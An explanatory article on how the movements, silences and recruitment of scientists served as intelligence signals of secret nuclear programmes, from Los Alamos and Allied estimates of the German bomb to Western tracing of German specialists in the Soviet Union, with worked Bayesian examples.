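# Disappearances, moves and recruitment of key scientists as warning signs

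## What is a personnel signal, and why would it reveal a secret programme?

A personnel signal is a change in where specialists are, whom they work for or whom an organisation is hiring, which outsiders can observe and treat as evidence of something hidden. Governments have looked for these signals since the Second World War, mostly to find out whether another state was building nuclear weapons. Even if a state fences off a laboratory, it has to take the staff from somewhere, and the people they leave behind may notice. In the 2020s outsiders have begun to apply the same reasoning to companies that develop artificial intelligence.

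One of the simplest cases comes from the American bomb project. In 1943 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, then teaching at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, wrote to his friend John von Neumann to ask about war work. He was invited to join an unidentified project whose physics had something to do with the interior of stars. When he learned that he would be going to New Mexico, he borrowed a guidebook to the state from the library. He recalled in *Vita*, printed in the journal Los Alamos Science in 1987, that the slip at the back listed earlier borrowers, including Joan Hinton, David Frisch, Joseph McKibben and other colleagues who had been vanishing from Madison without saying where they were going. *Stan Ulam*, a staff biography from the Los Alamos laboratory, includes the same story but draws on Ulam's own memoirs, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

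The Manhattan Project had a similar leak near its Los Alamos laboratory. The public library in Santa Fe, the nearest town, kept a register of borrowers. According to Atlas Obscura's *The Librarian Who Guarded the Manhattan Project’s Secrets*, a letter from the library to its borrowers caused a small crisis when it reached Los Alamos, where security staff wanted to know how the library had got so many scientists' names.

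### Five kinds of signal

In a disappearance, a specialist whom others could follow through teaching, publications or conferences drops out of sight, as Ulam's colleagues in Madison did. It becomes a relocation when the observer also knows or can work out the destination, as Ulam could from the library slip. A relocation is usually more useful, because the observer can compare the destination with whatever else he knows about the place.

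Recruitment means that a state or an organisation seeks out particular people. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis (2013) infers from a 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach the making of electronics for fast-acting detonators. In a resignation, a specialist leaves, sometimes with a public explanation, and outsiders ask what he or she knew. A job advertisement can be the earliest signal because the organisation publishes which skills it lacks before anyone has moved, although organisations also advertise posts that they never fill.

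All five have dull explanations. Scientists retire, fall ill, follow a spouse, quarrel with a head of department or take a better salary.

Warning analysis, the branch of intelligence work that tries to detect dangers before they arrive, relies on indicators. An indicator is an observable event that analysts choose in advance because it should occur if a feared development is under way. To choose indicators, they work backwards from what the development requires. Dennis gives an incomplete list of what a country needs for a bomb: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to test. For each item, an analyst can ask what an outsider would see if a government were acquiring it. Analysts choose indicators in advance because odd events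 happen almost every month, and an analyst who starts from one can usually find a theory to fit it.

An event may be necessary for a programme and still be a poor indicator of one. Every bomb programme hires physicists, but so do universities. Recruiting people who know how to machine plutonium would be a much stronger sign, since hardly anyone else needs that skill.

### Why people might give a programme away

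The case for watching people depends on a programme needing skills that few people have and that it cannot get from documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known version of this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy (a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*), from tacit knowledge, which nobody has formulated and perhaps nobody can, and which people learn by practice and from colleagues. From the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers, they concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing a bomb. If design work stopped and no younger generation learned from the old one, they argued, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and getting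 them back would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

The physicists of the 1940s did not expect the atomic bomb to require so many people. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an account in The Independent. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

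Later cases also suggest that building a bomb takes knowledge that documents don't convey. The Soviet Union had documents on the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years to build its own, slightly longer than the original project had taken. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one explosion did not bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis, who describes both cases, acknowledges that neither is a pure test of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry in those four years and the Livermore designers had deliberately tried novel materials and techniques. But Livermore had every other advantage, including the same government and the same secrets.

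If a programme cannot get the knowledge it needs from documents, it has to bring in people who have it. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, the early atom smasher he invented there, but Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, still brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington. The number of people worth watching may be small. American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer with sound judgment, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers, few enough that a foreign intelligence service could in principle have kept a file on each.

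The figure of 50 is not independent support for MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, because Dennis takes it from research by scholars who include them. It also counts people who could judge small changes to highly developed weapons. A government that wants one crude device may need less expertise, and it will also depend on machinists and assemblers, who do not appear on lists of famous physicists.

Dennis also thinks that people can overstate the barrier. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. The first bomb designers had no experience of bombs and gained it during the project, drawing on skills from experimental physics, metallurgy and even amateur radio. Anyone who starts today at least knows that a bomb is possible. Britain and the Soviet Union largely reinvented the craft for themselves. Equipment can also replace skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a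 method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

If a country can recreate the skill with its own chemists and physicists, no foreign bomb designer has to cross a border, and the only signal may be local people leaving ordinary jobs. A personnel signal that worked when only a few people could carry out a technique will also weaken once the technique is available as a ready-made product.

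### Four things a signal might show

If an observer is right that something lies behind a scientist's move, they might draw conclusions about whether a secret programme exists, where it is, how far it has advanced, or what its leaders intend. People tend to treat these conclusions as the same, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Ulam already knew that a project existed because he had been invited to join it. The library slip was excellent evidence of where it was, but he learned its purpose from von Neumann, who told him about plutonium and the problem of assembling it after he arrived. A stranger who found the same slip would have learned only that several Wisconsin scientists had taken an interest in New Mexico.

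It is harder to judge from a programme's staff how far it has progressed, because much the same people work there in the year before success as in the year of success. At the end of the Second World War, the Soviet Union was already known to have good physicists. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence agencies nevertheless put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at 1953, and Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, predicted it would take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

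Intention is the hardest, because reactors, fuel plants and the people who run them serve civilian and military ends alike. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, describes an October 1965 report by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. It said that India could make a nuclear weapon within twelve to eighteen months of deciding to, but that as far as the committee knew, India had not decided. The committee overrated India's capability but was right to treat capability and intention as separate questions. India exploded a device in May 1974, called it peaceful, and decided on an arsenal only in 1989. Argentina pursued its own full nuclear fuel cycle and probably never intended to build a bomb. Both countries needed nuclear specialists throughout, so counting them would hardly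 have shown which would end up with weapons.

### How much a signal should change one's mind

The rule for weighing a signal is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a programme exists divided by the probability that it does not, as the analyst judged them before the signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the signal is if the programme exists as if it does not. The posterior odds are the odds the analyst should assign after seeing the signal.

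In an invented example, an analyst gives a country a 5 per cent chance of having a secret programme. Several of its senior physicists then stop publishing. She estimates this would happen in 60 per cent of countries with a programme and in 10 per cent of countries without one. Her prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, which is 6. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 6 to 19, a probability of 6 in 25, or 24 per cent.

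Counting cases shows why the answer is so low. Among 1,000 such countries, 50 have a programme, and 30 of those show the signal. Of the 950 without a programme, 95 also show it. So 95 of the 125 signals are false alarms. The signal is still useful, because it raises the probability of a programme almost fivefold, from 5 per cent to 24 per cent. If the signal is absent and the physicists go on publishing, the probability falls to about 2.3 per cent.

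The signal's value as evidence depends heavily on its base rate, which is how often scientists go quiet for ordinary reasons. The table keeps the 5 per cent prior and the 60 per cent fixed, and changes only the share of countries without a programme that show the signal.

| Signal seen without a programme | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a programme after the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 60 | 76 per cent |
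| 10 per cent | 6 | 24 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 2 | 10 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 1 | 5 per cent |

In the last row the analyst has learned nothing, however strange the silence may have felt to her. (Strictly, scientists in countries with a programme also move for ordinary reasons, so the 60 per cent ought to rise a little as well. That softens the effect without removing it.)

Several signals together can be much stronger evidence than one. Two signals that each have a likelihood ratio of 6 give a combined ratio of 36, which raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 65 per cent, but only if the signals are independent given the presence or absence of a programme. Ten physicists who leave a department because the university is closing it count as one event. Counting deaths among scientists without asking how many would have died anyway is a similar mistake.

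The 60 and the 10 are the weak point, because analysts have to guess them, and a tally of known cases can at best suggest rough values. Writing the guesses down is still worthwhile, because unaided judgment does badly here. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". It also notes that such officials rarely state their uncertainty explicitly, and that their accuracy is hard to measure because the events they care about are rare.

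### Which way the errors have gone

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that appears to be the early version of a 2014 article by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, covers sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. The paper attributes this mainly to policy-related causes, with smaller contributions from culture, organisations and institutions.

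That finding covers only states believed to have tried. To replace the 10 per cent in the invented example with a real figure, an analyst would need data on countries that never tried. The result is therefore a reason for caution about estimates of how far a programme has got, but it is much weaker evidence of how often analysts imagine a programme where there is none.

Some of the lean towards overestimating may have been deliberate. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA volume on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, describes analysts who hedged towards the most plausible worst case, on the view that an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. This can be a sensible rule for deciding how much to spend on defence, but it is a mistake in estimating, because the reader may add his own margin of safety on top.

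The tendency to overestimate is not universal. The Soviet bomb came years earlier than the Americans expected, and *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds that the three services it compares did not usually overestimate the risk from India and Argentina, except where they expected an arms race. More information about a government's intentions did not reliably make them more accurate. Two countries are a small sample, however, and an arms race is also when a government is most likely to worry about where its rival's physicists have gone.

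## What did the whereabouts of physicists reveal in the Second World War?

For much of the war, Britain and the United States tried to find out whether Germany was building an atomic bomb. One of the better clues was that most German physicists had not moved. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, noticed this. In March 1940 he and Otto Frisch had written the first technical account of a practical atomic weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum, so he had some idea of whom a bomb project would need.

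Peierls told the story to the historian Mark Walker in 1985, in an interview held by the American Institute of Physics. Early in the war, British intelligence officers asked him, through an intermediary, how they could find out what was going on in Germany. He advised them to follow the people most likely to be involved, and to check whether they were away from their universities or had a lot of visitors. He sent a list that began with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist. The officers replied that this was peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record that he had left the country. Peierls was horrified. He said that British intelligence later put a very good man in charge, but in the meantime he decided to see what he could learn from publications.

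### What the lecture lists could show

Each semester the journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* printed a list of the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls thought the lists were impossible to fake, because people in the town would notice if a professor wasn't giving his listed lectures. The lists showed practically all the German physicists in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, and not only because of atomic work.

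Heisenberg was one of the exceptions, since he was not lecturing. At Leipzig, where Heisenberg was a professor, a student published what was obviously a thesis and thanked Friedrich Hund for his help but not Heisenberg, although the subject would have interested him. Heisenberg did give one very formal lecture, in Vienna as Peierls remembered it, but the material was old. Peierls also checked who was summarizing papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal, and found Karl Wirtz among them. From this evidence he listed people who were probably involved, though he admitted to Walker that he had missed some. In the American Institute of Physics recording, he said his main impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

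The same rule for weighing evidence applies when the expected signal is missing. An analyst might begin with even odds that Germany has a crash programme, and guess that lecture lists would look normal in 5 per cent of countries with such a programme and 80 per cent of countries without one. The likelihood ratio is then 5 divided by 80, or 1/16, and normal lists lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. A project of a few dozen people would affect the lists much less. If they would look normal in 75 per cent of countries with a project that small, the probability falls only to 48 per cent. Peierls could therefore come close to ruling out an effort on the American scale, but he could learn very little about a small one from the lists alone.

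Germany did have a small fission programme. *Eine Waffenschmiede* (Walker, 2014) describes how German Army Ordnance took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin at the start of the war and made it the central site of its fission research. Heisenberg advised the institute at first and became its director in 1942. He, Wirtz and their colleagues worked on reactors and isotope separation, and they clearly knew that both could lead to a bomb. So Peierls was right to suspect Heisenberg and Wirtz, and right that there was no crash programme.

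However, he told the story forty years later, when he knew how it had ended, and he did not say when he had reached his conclusion or how sure he had been.

### How the Allies became sure

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. As The New York Review of Books notes, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had done the experiments in Germany in December 1938 that led to the discovery of fission, and there was worrying evidence about heavy water, which some reactors need. The Nuclear Museum describes émigré physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi as extremely worried. The Allies tended to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb unless there was evidence that they weren't.

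Some of the evidence against a German bomb came from Germans. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, Wirtz and two other physicists visited the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway in the summer of 1942 and secretly told the Norwegian resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. Many American intelligence officers suspected disinformation. The British also had a detailed report from Paul Rosbaud, a source they trusted. The lecture lists contained far less detail, but they were still useful because a government can send three physicists abroad with a false story much more easily than it can keep a whole profession lecturing for show.

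By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme, according to Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. They could account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of an industrial effort. The Americans were not convinced, and early in 1944 Leslie Groves still expressed doubts in a memorandum to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington.

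Part of the explanation may be that the Americans started this kind of work late. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes how scientists at first ran an ad hoc effort through their European contacts and learned nothing that anyone could act on. Groves took control of it in the summer of 1943. The Americans made little effort to collect information on Japan, partly because their physicists told them that Japan had too few capable atomic scientists to build a bomb. They also thought that it lacked the raw materials and the industry. Here too they were counting physicists, but unlike Peierls, they did not look up what those physicists were doing.

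For Germany, Groves wanted physical proof. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and then Germany. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and the original detachment had only six scientists, according to the Nuclear Museum. The mission's scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, knew Heisenberg personally. The Americans briefed Goudsmit only partially on their own project, so that he could question captured Germans without revealing its secrets.

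Goudsmit found a few clues in France and the Netherlands that pointed to the university at Strasbourg. According to HistoryNet, the Nazis had installed several leading German scientists there and ordered new equipment for nuclear research. The Alsos team arrived in November 1944, as soon as Allied troops entered the city. The man they most wanted, Heisenberg's close collaborator Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away in Germany, and the scientists they caught would not talk. But Weizsäcker had left his papers behind, including calculations and letters.

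Groves called the Strasbourg material "the most complete, dependable and factual information we have obtained", according to The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023). Secret assessments then found that Germany had made practically no progress towards a bomb and that its effort was not large. Goudsmit had already concluded in November, before the mission's report on the university (Roop, *The University of Strasbourg*, 29 December 1944), that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. By the spring of 1945 the mission had seen enough of Germany itself to be certain.

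Evidence about people and the absence of factories made the British confident about a year before the Americans, who were not persuaded until they had captured documents. Groves said the papers tended to confirm what he already believed, that the Germans were now behind, so he cannot have dismissed the earlier evidence altogether. The whereabouts of scientists also helped the Americans by leading Alsos to Strasbourg.

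Having learned how little the Germans had done, Goudsmit decided that Heisenberg's group had failed because they had not understood the physics of a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) contrasts this with Walker's explanation, which it calls still definitive. Walker's explanation is that German officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. If that date is right, Groves took over American atomic intelligence at least six months after the Germans had stopped being a serious competitor.

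### Flerov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from the silence of Western scientists that they were secretly working on nuclear weapons. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. When he came across some recent foreign journals, he saw that the articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its nuclear research and build a bomb.

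Accounts differ on what was missing. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, says that Flerov noticed nobody was publishing on the subject and, specifically, that nobody was citing his discovery. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a similar remark by Igor Golovin, a supporter of the Soviet project, about the complete lack of any American response. A lack of citations could simply mean that nobody found Flerov's paper interesting. The disappearance of the whole subject is much harder to explain away, especially since physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery.

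Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) traces physicists' silence about fission to Szilard rather than to a bomb project. In early 1939 he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, published that April, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments. Once war broke out, physicists in France, Germany and Britain withheld anything of military interest, but Americans went on publishing. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists on the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few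 weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

That was about two years before the Manhattan Project. In late 1940 the gap showed only that some physicists were afraid of a bomb, so a reader who inferred a large American bomb programme from it would have been wrong. By 1942 the same inference was right. The gap lasted into 1946. APS News (2024) describes a letter from April of that year telling the editor of the *Physical Review* that the army wished to relax the restrictions.

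Self-censorship revealed that physicists were keeping something secret, but it protected the contents. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which showed that it would work in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the figure. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. On that view, the self-censorship that Breit and Szilard promoted was worthwhile, even though Flerov inferred the secrecy from it.

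Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. V. A. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged the military use of atomic energy more than a year before. Soviet intelligence also had a source inside the British project, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom Peierls had recruited to the project. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his offer to the Russians to late 1941. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* cites a Soviet file saying he handed over material in September of that year, while The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942. If either of the two earlier dates is right, he was ahead of Flerov. He could also describe what the British were doing, whereas Flerov could only infer that the Americans were doing something.

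Even in Scientific Russia's admiring account, the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His inference was still useful as a check, because it came from public journals and did not depend on trusting a spy. He later worked on the Soviet bomb, and in 1945 he went to Germany to investigate its atomic project, the same year the Soviet Union began bringing German atomic specialists back to work there.

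German scientists could see the same gap in publications but drew no conclusion from it. After the war the Allies held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Hahn remarked there that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940, though publication actually stopped several months later. After Hiroshima, Weizsäcker recalled that an acquaintance named van der Grinten had written to him in 1940 that he was separating isotopes with General Electric. Weizsäcker said that van der Grinten wasn't very good, but that the Americans' use of him showed they were working on it.

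Wellerstein finds it odd that the Germans were less observant than Flerov, given how many physicists their own institutes had lost to emigration. He attributes this to poor coordination of their project and their belief that they were ahead. If they did not fear an Allied lead, they had no reason to look for signs of one.

Groves took the danger seriously enough to plant false information about who was working on the project. In June 1944 the Americans caught some German agents arriving from Portugal, and his security staff wanted to use them to tell Berlin that nobody in the United States was working on atomic energy. Groves preferred a message saying that certain people at certain universities were doing certain work, and naming only people who had nothing to do with the project. His biographer Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, explains that Groves thought a small academic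 effort was more believable than none. Wellerstein replied that a German with better technical advice should have asked why Fermi was not on the list.

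## How did Western intelligence trace scientists inside the Soviet closed cities?

The Allies held ten of Germany's leading atomic scientists at Farm Hall, but the Soviet Union recruited or carried off several hundred others. For the next ten years, American and British intelligence tracked these Germans to learn about Soviet atomic work. The most secret parts of that work took place in closed cities, which were built around secret facilities, left off maps and barred to outsiders. Very little information came out about the Soviet scientists who lived there. The Germans mostly lived elsewhere, sometimes close by, and they had families at home to write to.

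Most public information about the search comes from Henry Lowenhaupt, who took part in it. He described it in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a 1967 article for the CIA's in-house journal that the agency released in 1994. He presents the search mainly as a success but also records several wrong turns.

According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the CIA's analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had expected to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, much as Peierls had followed Germany's. But Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in public when the war began, and by March 1948 the CIA's field reports claimed that no useful scientific information of any kind was leaving the Soviet Union.

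### Who had gone east

In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. All of them had made uranium metal for the German project at the Auer company. Four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, London reported that Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow, and that Adolf Thiessen, who had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry, was in a Soviet camp with eighteen fellow workers, waiting to go. Hertz, a Nobel laureate, had discovered how to separate isotopes by gaseous diffusion, in which lighter gas molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster than heavier ones.

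Most such departures meant little on their own, because the Soviet Union was recruiting many hundreds of German scientists and technicians for all sorts of programmes. Riehl's was a much stronger signal, because making pure uranium metal was a narrow speciality. By the end of 1945, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues could see that well over a hundred technicians were gathering around a few good scientists for atomic work. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) puts the full number at about 400.

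The analysts knew what each leader was good at, but they did not know where the groups were or what the Soviets had asked them to do. In early 1946, agents in East Germany reported that Hertz, Thiessen, the cyclotron builder Manfred von Ardenne and the physical chemist Max Vollmer were on the Black Sea coast near Sukhumi, waiting for builders to finish their laboratories.

The biophysicist Adolf Krebs provided more information. The Soviets had flown him to Moscow for a job interview without his consent. They then let him go home, and he promptly crossed to the West. (Steury dates this to late 1946 and Lowenhaupt to early 1947.) He said that the people at Sukhumi were working on isotope separation and heavy water, and that Riehl's group was making uranium metal on a production scale at Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Krebs had also heard that the Soviets had surveyed territory east of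 the Urals for a group of reactor physicists under Heinz Pose, and the analysts wrongly presumed that the group was there.

Krebs and others defected after their interviews, which showed the Soviets how much a visitor could give away. From then on, officials told East Germans nothing about the scientists in Russia. They strictly censored every letter, and all of them carried the same return address, Post Box 1037P, Main Post Office, Moscow.

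### Sorting the letters

The shared address hid where each writer lived, but it showed who belonged to the atomic programme. Another team of Germans worked on heavy water at a Moscow institute, but their letters did not come from Post Box 1037P because a different ministry ran the institute. The United States Army Security Agency intercepted most of the mail, and British analysts compared the letters in detail.

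Western intelligence began by using letters home to work out who lived in the same compound. The censors let family news through, and people in the same compound wrote about the same events. Seven writers mentioned a small child who had died after playing with matches. Two of them, Felicitas Jahn and Liselotte Steenbeck, also mentioned an outbreak of scarlet fever, as did a Frau Schrottke, which connected her to the seven. Someone else wrote that the Bernhardts had visited the Schrottkes on Saturday and the Schrottkes had returned the visit on Sunday, which linked the Bernhardts to the group. When a man named Bergengruen complained about a "bull in a china shop", a letter from Jahn identified the bull as Helmut Hepp.

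A shared mention of scarlet fever is fairly weak evidence that two letters came from the same place, because the disease could break out in two places in the same winter. Matching accounts of a child's death are stronger evidence, because two children are much less likely to die in the same way at the same time in different places. The analysts had hundreds of letters, with enough overlaps of both kinds to identify seven groups.

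| Leader | Work | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gustav Hertz | Isotope separation | Agudzeri, near Sukhumi |
| Manfred von Ardenne | Isotope separation | Sinop, near Sukhumi |
| Adolf Thiessen | Barriers for gaseous diffusion | Sinop, near Sukhumi |
| Max Vollmer | Heavy water | Sukhumi, then Moscow |
| Nikolaus Riehl | Uranium metal | Elektrostal |
| Heinz Pose | Reactors | Obninsk |
| Hans Born | Biological effects of radiation | Sungul, near Kyshtym |

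Some of the entries for work and place came from agents, defectors and returning prisoners of war. For the last two rows, analysts had to work out the place from the letters.

### Finding the Born group

Born's biophysicists left Elektrostal, where they had been with Riehl, around the beginning of 1948, and nobody in the West knew where they had gone. Their letters described hilly country that sounded like the Urals. The censors had cut so much that the writers wrote a great deal about the weather, and in 1951 British scientific intelligence decided to use those descriptions to find the group.

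For a given day, the analysts compared the weather that known members of the group had described with weather charts of the Soviet Union. They marked the areas with matching weather on a transparent sheet, then repeated this for about a dozen days and laid the sheets over one another. The group had to be in an area marked on every sheet.

If each day's weather description fitted half of the Soviet Union, and the days were independent, twelve days would narrow the location to one part in 4,096 of the country, or about 5,500 square kilometres. But neighbouring districts share their weather day after day, so the sheets rule out much less. The British were left with a stretch of the Urals extending some 100 to 200 miles north and south of Sverdlovsk, with the north very slightly more likely.

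Western intelligence narrowed down the group's location using a letter from a man named Rintelen, who had travelled from Sukhumi to join it. After a long train journey, he spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which had to be Moscow because no other Soviet city had one. He left that evening and on 12 December reached what he called the next large town to his destination. The following evening he took another train for five hours, and he arrived on 14 December after a two-hour bus ride.

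The analysts looked in the railway timetables for a journey in which a traveller would have to wait until the next day for his connection. The large town could be Perm, on the Moscow side of the Urals, or Sverdlovsk. (Chelyabinsk lay outside the area that the weather had defined.)

| Possible destination | Connecting train | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kizel, northern Urals | Left Perm at 4.20 p.m., took five hours | No. He could have caught it on the 12th |
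| Nizhniy Tagil area | Left Perm at 11.50 a.m., arrived near midnight | No. He could have caught it on the 12th |
| Places served by five evening trains | Left Sverdlovsk after 6 p.m. | No. He could have caught one on the 12th |
| Kamyshlov | Left Sverdlovsk at 1 p.m. and 3.25 p.m., took five hours | Probably not. The wait fits, but the town is well east of the foothills |
| Kyshtym | Left Sverdlovsk at 2.20 p.m., took five hours | Yes. His train from Moscow arrived too late to catch it |

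All the evening trains from Moscow were due in Sverdlovsk between 3.20 and 5.02 p.m., so a traveller to Kyshtym had to stay overnight. The group therefore lived about two hours by bus from Kyshtym, a distance the analysts estimated at 20 or 30 miles.

This argument has weak steps. Rintelen wrote that he left in the evening, but the Kyshtym train left at 2.20 in the afternoon. Lowenhaupt suggests that a ride from 2.30 to 7.30 might well have seemed an evening one at that latitude in midwinter. The argument also assumes that Rintelen took the first train he could. If he had stayed the night in Perm because he was tired or the train was full, the northern towns would be possible again. Kyshtym was also an attractive answer because it was near the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, and biophysicists who study radiation might well work near a reactor. Lowenhaupt doesn't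 say whether the analysts had this in mind when they accepted the afternoon train.

But they were right. Prisoners of war who came home in 1954 confirmed that the group had worked at Sungul, near Kyshtym. The CIA later judged it the least important of the German groups to the Soviet programme. Oleynikov (2000), drawing on Soviet and German sources in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, agrees that the laboratory never dealt with production or high-priority technology. He thinks it mainly gave useful employment to people who had ended up in the custody of the Soviet security police. The most ingenious detective work in the hunt had therefore found people of relatively little importance to the programme, but they were worth finding because they lived about 20 miles from a closed city and, as it turned out, handled its waste.

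### Obninsk and the eclipse

Analysts located Pose's reactor group in a similar way. American readers of the mail worked out that the group was two and a half hours from Moscow by train, that its members swam in a river, and that builders were putting up new suburbs around them. Using maps and timetables, they suggested that the group was in the Maloyaroslavets area, south-west of Moscow. The British then searched a much larger stock of letters and found that the return trains from Moscow did not "fit well", that a market town was half an hour away by bus, and that the nearest big hospital was 15 kilometres away.

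Obnino station fitted the clues. It was 15 kilometres from Maloyaroslavets, near where the railway crossed the river Protva. The only morning train to Moscow left at 7.50, and the possible return trains left at 1.00, 2.40 and 4.30 in the afternoon, so a day trip left little more time in Moscow than it took to travel there and back. About ten other places were two and a half hours from Moscow by train, but few were near a river where people could swim, and those few were either large towns or had excellent evening trains.

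In August 1953 Western attachés photographed the site from the railway. Their pictures showed a stack almost 210 feet high with a blower house, which a reactor usually needs. By then most of the Germans had left for Sukhumi. In 1954 the Soviet Union announced that the world's first atomic power station had started up at the same place, which it called Obninsk.

By 1953 most of the scientists were using a post box in Sukhumi, but the only evidence that they lived there was the postmarks, which a censor could have arranged. Then a Miss Verena Weber wrote to her aunt that the solar eclipse of 30 June 1954 had lasted from half past four to half past six and covered 97 per cent of the sun. Someone who sees 97 per cent must be in a narrow strip to one side of the path of the total eclipse, and the time shows roughly how far along the strip. The US Naval Observatory calculated slightly more than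 97 per cent for Sukhumi, from about 4.23 to 6.35 p.m. Weber's times were only approximate, but her account, together with what other letters said about climate and plants, confirmed that the scientists were living in Sukhumi.

### The Biographic Register

The analysts also needed somewhere to keep biographic intelligence, meaning systematically collected facts about named individuals, such as their training, posts, addresses and contacts. The CIA set up an office for this in 1947, apparently with a staff of 23, according to the agency's internal history, *Biographic Register*. In July of that year the office filed information on 1,360 people and answered 35 requests. Filing so many names for so few requests was not necessarily wasteful, because nobody could know in advance which ones would matter.

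In the same month it began collecting everything the government's intelligence agencies had on scientists working in Russian territory. The file eventually contained about 10,000 names. In May 1948 the CIA became responsible for records on foreign scientists for the whole intelligence community. Analysts spent much of their time on the dull work of copying old and fragmentary data from other agencies onto punched cards. That September a senior official described the office as "in poor shape, working ineffectively, and suffering from poor morale". But by September 1953 the office had issued over 4,500 reports on German and Austrian specialists in the Soviet Union and published a register compiled from them.

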